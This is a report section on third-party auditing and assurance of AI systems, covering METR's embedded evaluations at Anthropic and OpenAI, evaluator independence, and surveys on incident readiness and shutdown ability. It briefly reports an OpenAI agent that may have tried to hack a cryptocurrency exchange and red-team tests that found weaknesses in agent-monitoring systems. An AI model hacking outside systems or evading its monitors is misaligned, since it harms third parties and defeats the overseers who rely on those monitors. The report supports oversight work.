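*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for more ordinary AI. It uses "audit" for a check of a system's results after launch, and "assurance" for a broader, more constructive examination that also covers the development process. Most of what it calls assurance would count as an audit in the usual sense.

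The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the communities it affects. The assessor then interviews them about each stage of the system's life and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor rates the process and the outcome separately for each topic, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The insurer's provider might have earned a respectable process rating for testing its March version but a poor outcome rating.

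The ratings lead to one of four grades for the whole system:

1. The assessor did not get enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and the state of the art.

Grade 1 is a particularly good idea because an assessor who has seen very little would otherwise have to pass or fail a system without knowing whether it is sound.

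Two members of the research team tried the procedure on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the document tool, which the company had already withdrawn, and seven about the housing tool, which was still in testing. They also showed the procedure to six experts, three from financial services, two from car manufacturing and one from a nonprofit. Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the procedure is sound, usable and able to find problems specific to each system. The tests also showed that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

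This is thin evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. They based the rating scale partly on the interviews about the document tool and then applied it to the same tool, so it was likely to fit. The experts judged the procedure after a ten-minute presentation and did not use it themselves. Nobody from an affected community took part in either trial, although the procedure calls for it, and in the housing case those people have the most to lose. To show that assurance improves AI systems, researchers would have to follow organisations for years and compare those that received assurance with those that did not. Kim and colleagues describe such a study but leave it for future work.

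### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has gone furthest in examining developers from the inside. It generally calls its work evaluation or risk assessment rather than auditing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

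Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it lets outsiders see the material and share their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators.

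Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and desks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

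METR's reviews from the following three weeks show how much such terms matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, still followed older and stricter terms. METR had much deeper access for two documents on AI that automates AI research, both published on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

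| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Work on automated research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for its assessment |
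| METR's conclusion | Catastrophic risk from misaligned models was probably low in July 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of 15 July, but they may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. An accurate headline that METR had confirmed the low risk would have left out most of what a safety team needed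 to know.

The review based on less evidence had no redactions, while Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the assessment based on much more. This difference is understandable, because an evaluator who sees little confidential information has little to reveal. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In return for the redactions, METR could state that they had taken place, list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and publish its main conclusions freely. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they cannot check reasoning that depends on the redacted evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

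### Whether METR is independent enough

When readers cannot check the evidence, they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement and independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

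The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank supervisor has legal powers and can stay even when the bank wants them to leave, whereas METR's main power is to publish, or to leave and explain why.

The argument about social ties is weaker, at least as a prediction of what METR will publish. Its October review was too critical to have been written to please a company. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. But public criticism is only partial evidence, because outsiders can't see what an evaluator with weaker social ties would have added.

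An evaluator may also depend financially on the company it evaluates. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Accenture would also evaluate its models from the inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code. It is therefore Anthropic's evaluator, supplier and major customer, so a harsh report could cost Accenture money in more than one way.

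Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. That is a sensible minimum, but it would not rule out Accenture's other interests. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so for now each company in effect sets the rules for its own evaluation.

Deep access also makes the auditor a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An organisation that commissions an audit should check the auditor's security as carefully as it would check a supplier's, especially if the auditor will see files that contain medical histories.

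### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissed researchers

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people, and Goodfire for studying models' internal workings. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime. The agreements should therefore set a maximum delay, and the assessor should disclose any delay it accepts.

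Using four assessors makes it less likely that a problem will go unnoticed because one team is friendly or overworked, but it may leave gaps, because no one assesses a risk that falls outside all four scopes. Two of the assessors also have ties or histories that complicate their independence. Transluce had earlier published evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange, and its future findings could include material that OpenAI may redact. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested in Goodfire in 2025.

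The announcement followed a dispute over how staff should deal with outside evaluators. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

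The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the investigation, the policies and the messages. A company may have good reason to punish someone for sending secrets to an outsider, even a trusted one, but it may also use a broad confidentiality policy to get rid of an awkward employee. OpenAI continued to cooperate with METR, which on 22 October published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The test had uncovered new vulnerabilities. This continued cooperation does not show why the company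 dismissed the researchers.

Auditors depend on employees to tell them what managers have left out. If staff think they could lose their jobs for talking to an auditor, they will keep to the approved documents. The audit agreement should therefore state what information employees may share and through which channel. It should also state that nobody will be disciplined for answering an auditor's questions within those limits. The auditor should be able to choose whom to interview and to speak to them without a manager present. Clear limits also protect the company, because it can show that someone who ignored them did so knowingly.

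### Questions to ask about any audit

In January 2027, the insurer commissions an external audit of its pricing model and intends to publish the audit. Readers will need the answers that the insurer and auditor agree on in advance.

| Question | What the insurer agrees | What should worry a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | A fixed fee, published with the report and payable whatever the result | The auditor also sells the company advice or software, or earns much of its income from it |
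| What was in scope? | The versions of the pricing model used since June 2026, and the handling of complaints about prices | The report covers "the company's AI" but names no system or version |
| What did the auditor see? | Quote logs without names, the provider's test results, and interviews with staff the auditor chose | Managers selected the documents, or the provider refused access |
| Against which criteria? | The 5% limit on price gaps and the law on discrimination, both fixed before the auditor saw any data | The company chose the criteria afterwards, or keeps them secret |
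| Who could edit the report? | The insurer may point out errors and remove personal data, and the auditor marks every removal | The company could veto the report, or the report does not mention editing rights |
| What changed? | The auditor returns after six months and publishes which findings are closed | The company promises improvements that nobody will check |

Payment by the audited company should not disqualify an auditor, because nearly all financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit. The share of the auditor's income that comes from the client is a better sign of independence. An audit firm can afford to lose a client that provides 2% of its revenue, but probably not one that provides 40%.

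Good audit criteria are hard to obtain. Many AI developers have published rules so vague that an auditor could hardly find a breach. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the safety frameworks they read use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. Some auditors also keep part of their criteria private. Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish the severity thresholds for their worked example but withhold most of the others as their firm's know-how. A client can still use a grade based on private thresholds, but an outsider cannot tell whether a stricter auditor would have given a worse one. The insurer should therefore insist on publishing the thresholds used to set its prices.

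An audit can also have an effect before publication. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found one of the conclusions inadequately supported. In May, METR (2026) released its original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly and promised a further review if the revision differed significantly. The insurer could likewise publish the auditor's first draft of each finding next to the final version, so that readers can see what the insurer persuaded the auditor to change.

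## What practitioners report about implementation

By the end of 2026, the fictional insurer has a working off switch, a tested price alarm and an auditor's list of things to fix. Few real organisations report getting this far. The evidence comes mainly from unchecked surveys in which people describe their own employers. Most of the sponsors sell audits, training, consulting or software to organisations that feel unprepared. The figures may still be right, but some of the headlines are stronger than the answers can support.

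### Whether organisations could stop an AI system

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, surveyed more than 3,400 people in those fields for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. When asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% did not know (ISACA, 2026). On a separate question, 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. The press releases paraphrase the questions, so seeing the exact wording could change how one reads the answers.

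Respondents who answered "do not know" may still work at organisations that can halt an AI system quickly. Someone who audits an insurer's investments, for example, would probably give that answer even if the head of pricing could switch off her model in minutes. In ISACA's March 2026 preview of the poll, 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour and 7% said it would take longer, so about four in five of those who named a time said an hour or less. That proportion may not hold for everyone else, because people who know the answer probably work at better-prepared organisations.

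In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026), 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly, while 39% did not know. Even if everyone who did not know worked somewhere with such a process, the remaining 49% would still work for organisations without one, provided they answered correctly.

Not knowing about the off switch can also itself be a failure. It does little harm if an investment auditor has never heard of it, but a great deal if the person on call at the weekend hasn't. The published results do not separate these two groups.

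For its 2026 release on Europe, ISACA polled 681 people between 6 and 22 February. Of the respondents, 59% did not know how quickly they could halt a system, and 21% said within half an hour. ISACA infers that at most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for longer than that, but this counts every "do not know" as a slow response. The poll also found that 42% were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 11% were completely confident. Confidence is weak evidence of ability, however, and the insurer's managers sincerely gave their board a response time that was wrong by 26 days.

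### Incident plans and exercises

ISACA also runs a yearly cybersecurity survey. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, 71% of organisations had run no AI incident exercises, 30% had not begun to address their response to AI incidents, and 3% had mature, formal playbooks for them.

The 71%, 3% and 30% figures probably cover only the European respondents. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) gives 64%, rather than 71%, for the whole sample of more than 1,800 security professionals, and notes that the 494 in Europe reported fewer exercises. Worldwide, 8% held regular exercises for AI incidents, and another 17% included such incidents in broader cyber exercises. Combined exercises may be more sensible for a company with one security team.

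Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) seems to contradict these results. In this survey, 44% of respondents said their organisation maintained incident response procedures specific to AI. The 525 respondents, surveyed between 13 April and 11 May, were involved in AI governance at US companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue.

Schellman's 44% and ISACA's 3% can both be true because a procedure is much easier to produce than a mature playbook. A two-page document that nobody has rehearsed would count towards the first figure but not the second. In ISACA's survey, 48% of respondents worldwide had no AI playbook or did not know whether they had one, so up to 52% had one in some form, which is consistent with both figures. The figures may also differ because Schellman surveyed people who work on AI governance, whereas ISACA surveyed security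 staff, who may never have seen a procedure that the legal department keeps.

Two other surveys asked about AI governance that goes beyond a document but falls short of a mature programme. Grant Thornton surveyed 950 business leaders in ten industries between 23 February and 18 March for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a December study in which the audit and consulting firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders.

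| What respondents said their organisation had | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response procedures specific to AI | 44% | Schellman's 525 people in AI governance |
| A tested response plan for AI incidents | 20% | Grant Thornton's 950 business leaders |
| A documented shutdown process, regularly tested | 12% | ISACA's 3,400 professionals |
| Regular exercises for AI incidents | 8% | ISACA's 1,800 security professionals |
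| Monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all AI agents | 6% | EY's 1,754 leaders |
| Mature, formal playbooks for AI incidents | 3% | Probably ISACA's 494 European security professionals |

The samples differ too much to subtract one row from another, so it would be wrong to conclude that exactly 24% of companies have an untested procedure. But the general pattern is believable, because one person can write a procedure in a few days, while regular exercises take many people's time every year.

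### Readiness for an audit

Schellman, which sells AI compliance audits, found that 74% of respondents thought their organisation could pass one today, while 27% described their governance programme as fully mature. Both figures are self-assessments and nobody audited the companies, so the survey doesn't show that "Only 27% Actually Are" audit-ready, as the press release's headline claims. A company can also pass an audit without a fully mature programme, because certifiers accept a plan for correcting minor problems.

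Only 57% said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17% of all respondents expected to pass an audit without one. This is better evidence of overconfidence, though some may have had a less demanding audit in mind than ISO/IEC 42001, which requires such a policy. Others may have counted their acceptable-use rules, which 64% said were formal and communicated to staff. By the same calculation, at least 30% expected to pass without AI incident procedures.

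In a survey by Grant Thornton, which sells advice on AI governance, 78% of respondents lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, almost the opposite of Schellman's headline result. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since someone who is fairly confident would count as ready in Schellman's survey but not in Grant Thornton's. The respondents also had different jobs. About three quarters of Grant Thornton's worked in operations or finance, while Schellman's worked on AI governance and were partly assessing their own work.

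The reported share of organisations with an AI policy depends heavily on who is asked and what counts as a policy. In ISACA's AI Pulse Poll, 38% of respondents reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives a figure of 98%, from a September survey by EY (2026). The respondents were 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, which are the most likely to have written a policy. Yet 26% of them said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

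### What companies did after an incident

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) presents a Censuswide survey that asked executives whether an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. Incidents included agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions and security breaches. Eighty per cent said yes, and 40% of those, about a third of the whole sample, reported a change to their AI governance policy or framework in response. According to Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026), the survey ran between 14 and 24 September and covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

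IBM, which sells AI and consulting, presents the 40% as a sign that governance is lagging. Nordqvist points out that a company may retrain staff or change its software without changing its policy. The insurer's new alarm and telephone script, for instance, did not require a new AI policy. It would have been better to ask whether the company had removed the cause and checked that the repair worked.

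The 80% figure is also ambiguous, because it could mean that serious failures are common or that staff are good at passing bad news upwards. Similarly, a board may hear of no incidents because its systems are safe or because employees are afraid to report problems. In EY's September survey, 36% of respondents reported an AI incident with material negative effects, a stricter criterion than an incident reaching the board. With only 202 respondents, sampling error alone could move that figure by about seven points in either direction.

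### Why a snapshot cannot show what came first

Several sponsors conclude from their data that companies should build governance before they expand their use of AI. Among Grant Thornton's respondents, 7% of those still piloting AI were very confident of passing an audit, compared with 74% of those who had fully integrated it. The firm describes these as "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey", and says that the leaders built the infrastructure first. But it surveyed each respondent only once, so the two groups are different organisations, and the survey did not track any of them from one stage to the next.

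At least three explanations fit the numbers. Good governance may have given some companies the confidence to expand, others may have expanded first and then needed governance to cope, or large budgets may have paid for both. The same explanations could account for Schellman's finding that 78% of organisations with mature governance had AI agents in production, against 22% of those with developing programmes.

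*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), published by the IAPP and the governance software company Credo AI, uses a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. Nearly 90% of organisations that used AI were working on AI governance, as were 30% of those that did not use it yet. Fuelle and Sentinella read the 30% as a possible sign of a "governance first" approach, but state that the data do not show whether AI use or governance work came first in organisations that use AI. Larger organisations were also more likely both to use AI and to work on AI governance.

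Researchers could settle the matter fairly easily by asking each company when its first AI system went live and when it had its first incident plan, exercise and audit, then checking the answers against documents. Such a study would also show whether companies move through the levels of maturity models like Microsoft's RAI-OM in order. Yearly polls do not help much with this. The rise from 28% to 38% in ISACA's polls shows that policies are becoming more common, but not what else those organisations already had.

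### Interviews and company accounts

Interviewees can give reasons that a questionnaire does not list. For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people in Switzerland between June and September 2024. Nine worked in responsible AI and two were academics who advise companies. The researchers then discussed the results with 13 people at a workshop in Zurich.

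The reported obstacles fall into five groups: money, organisational structure, concepts and techniques, culture, and regulation. Money came up most often. One interviewee complained of companies that expect to bring in experts for a couple of weeks and then be done. Others described a habit of waiting to see what competitors do, and several did not know which rules would apply in Switzerland.

Viganò and colleagues rate each group of obstacles by how quickly a company can change it on its own and how easily anyone can observe it. Structure is the most controllable, because a company can name an owner or change a job description without outside approval. Costs are the easiest to observe. Culture is the hardest to observe and takes years to change, while regulation is largely outside a company's control. The researchers worry that managers neglect problems they cannot measure, and see the ratings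 as a way to keep managers' attention on those problems. They set the ratings by judgement and expect them to vary between companies.

The IAPP report adds accounts from Mastercard, TELUS, Boston Consulting Group, Kroll, IBM, Randstad and Cohere. Fuelle and Sentinella see a common pattern in the newer programmes. While a company uses AI on a small scale, it often has a written policy but no dedicated staff. Once it decides that AI is central to its strategy, it hires or transfers people, trains others and sets up a formal programme. The companies supplied these accounts themselves, and a company with an embarrassing story would have had little reason to take part.

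None of this research covers incidents or audits in much detail. The IAPP survey listed more than 20 possible challenges in delivering AI governance, none of which concerned incident response or auditing. Viganò and colleagues mention incident response plans only as advice, within a wider contingency plan for outside shocks such as a sudden change in the law. The obstacles they found probably affect incident work too, but that is an inference. Microsoft's study of its own cloud services is unusual in counting real incidents.

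For *Relentless Defense* (2026), Cisco, which sells security products, asked 8,000 security practitioners what would have made the biggest difference in their last incident. Six in ten named an organisational problem, such as disconnected teams, scattered data or missing skills, rather than a technical limitation. The question covered security incidents in general, few of which may have involved a failing AI system.

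### Recurring obstacles

Organisations report having assigned responsibility for AI risk, but it is less clear who answers for a particular harm. In IBM's survey, 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. When asked who was responsible for harm caused by AI agents, however, only 17% named the chief information or technology officer, the most common answer. This variation is not necessarily a bad sign, because every company could have a clear owner but choose a different role. ISACA's poll is more worrying, since 20% of respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

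Some owners also lack the authority their role requires. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports that two thirds of the 2,000 senior technology executives in another IBM survey said they had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise. Someone in that position may be unable to do anything about an incident when they are called.

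More respondents to the IAPP survey reported poor understanding among existing staff than a shortage of qualified people. While 31% named a shortage of qualified AI professionals, 49% named a poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies, and 49% a poor understanding of the organisation's obligations. Smaller companies also struggle to find one person who knows AI, risk management and the law, because they cannot split the work into several jobs.

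In reporting on AI governance, 61% of the IAPP's respondents named missing metrics as a difficulty, more than named any other. Technical staff in the Swiss interviews were unsure how to measure whether an AI project is trustworthy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, which drew on older interviews with 24 practitioners, found that most companies reacted to problems instead of anticipating them. It attributed this partly to a lack of metrics. Missing metrics should be less of a problem for incident management than for other parts of governance, because a company can time how long it takes to stop a model and count overdue audit findings even if it struggles to define fairness.

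Many organisations know little about what their suppliers' AI does. In IBM's October survey, 54% of executives admitted gaps in how their governance covers AI at vendors and partners, 21% monitored third-party AI risk continuously and 13% required independent assurance or certification. TechRepublic's *Most EMEA Executives Don’t Fully Understand Their AI Dependencies* (2026) reports an earlier IBM study in which about 90% of executives did not fully understand their dependence on AI vendors, models and infrastructure, though an honest executive might never claim full understanding. Nearly three quarters would find it difficult to switch their main AI provider or model. This finding matters more in practice, because it means that many companies have no quick substitute if they must stop using it.

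In EY's September survey, 47% of respondents acknowledged that their organisation had bypassed its AI governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. One of the Swiss interviewees imagined being a business manager keen to see a project through: "I might consider ways to circumvent such checks." Auditors should therefore deliberately select releases made just before a deadline, because a random sample might include only one or two of them.

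Other figures on deadlines are harder to interpret. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) found in March that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, but this may not indicate a problem, since hardly any company vets exhaustively. The same poll found that 52% of AI initiatives within departments run without formal approval or oversight, which is more serious because responders and auditors may not know those systems exist. When deployment outpaces governance, 56% of executives in IBM's survey carry on within agreed risk limits and 33% delay. IBM does not describe those limits, so it is unclear whether the 56% are reckless.

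### What respondents say helped

Companies in the IAPP report mostly built on functions they already had. They added questions about AI to their privacy assessments, hired managers with experience in fields such as privacy, and involved specialists from several departments. This is cheaper than building new functions, but someone has to make sure the added questions also cover harms unrelated to privacy, such as unfair prices.

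Fuelle and Sentinella also say that appointing senior managers seems to lead to fewer difficulties with AI and with reporting on its governance. They may be right, but organisations that can afford senior appointments can usually also afford better tools and more staff.

The Swiss researchers recommend giving responsible AI its own budget, including its costs in every project plan, and promoting people for doing the work. For employees whose managers show no interest, they suggest finding allies in the legal and compliance departments and presenting the work as a way to reduce risk. The advice is sensible, but nobody in the study tested it. An internal auditor could be a particularly useful ally because auditors have direct access to the board.

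The most direct evidence in favour of audits comes from EY's September survey. Among organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and according to Neely the reviews changed deployment decisions. However, EY sells assurance, and the result does not show how serious the problems were or whether customers came to less harm. Companies may also send their riskiest projects for review, which would make finding problems more likely. A fairer test would review a random half of comparable projects and count the incidents in both halves over the following year.

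IBM asked executives what they would need by 2027 to manage agents that act without approval at each step. A third chose legal or contractual rules on vendors' liability, 32% defined thresholds for involving a human, 30% real-time monitoring and audit trails, and 29% the ability to halt agents immediately across the organisation. These are expectations rather than experience. ISACA's poll gives little reason to think that the other 71% left out the ability to halt agents because they already had it.

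The practitioners MIT Sloan Management Review interviewed said that media attention often moved internal work forward by making the risk to a company's reputation more visible. Regulation appears to have a similar effect. 41% of IBM's EU respondents said they were speeding up governance investment before the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, and another 35% said their compliance plans were on track.
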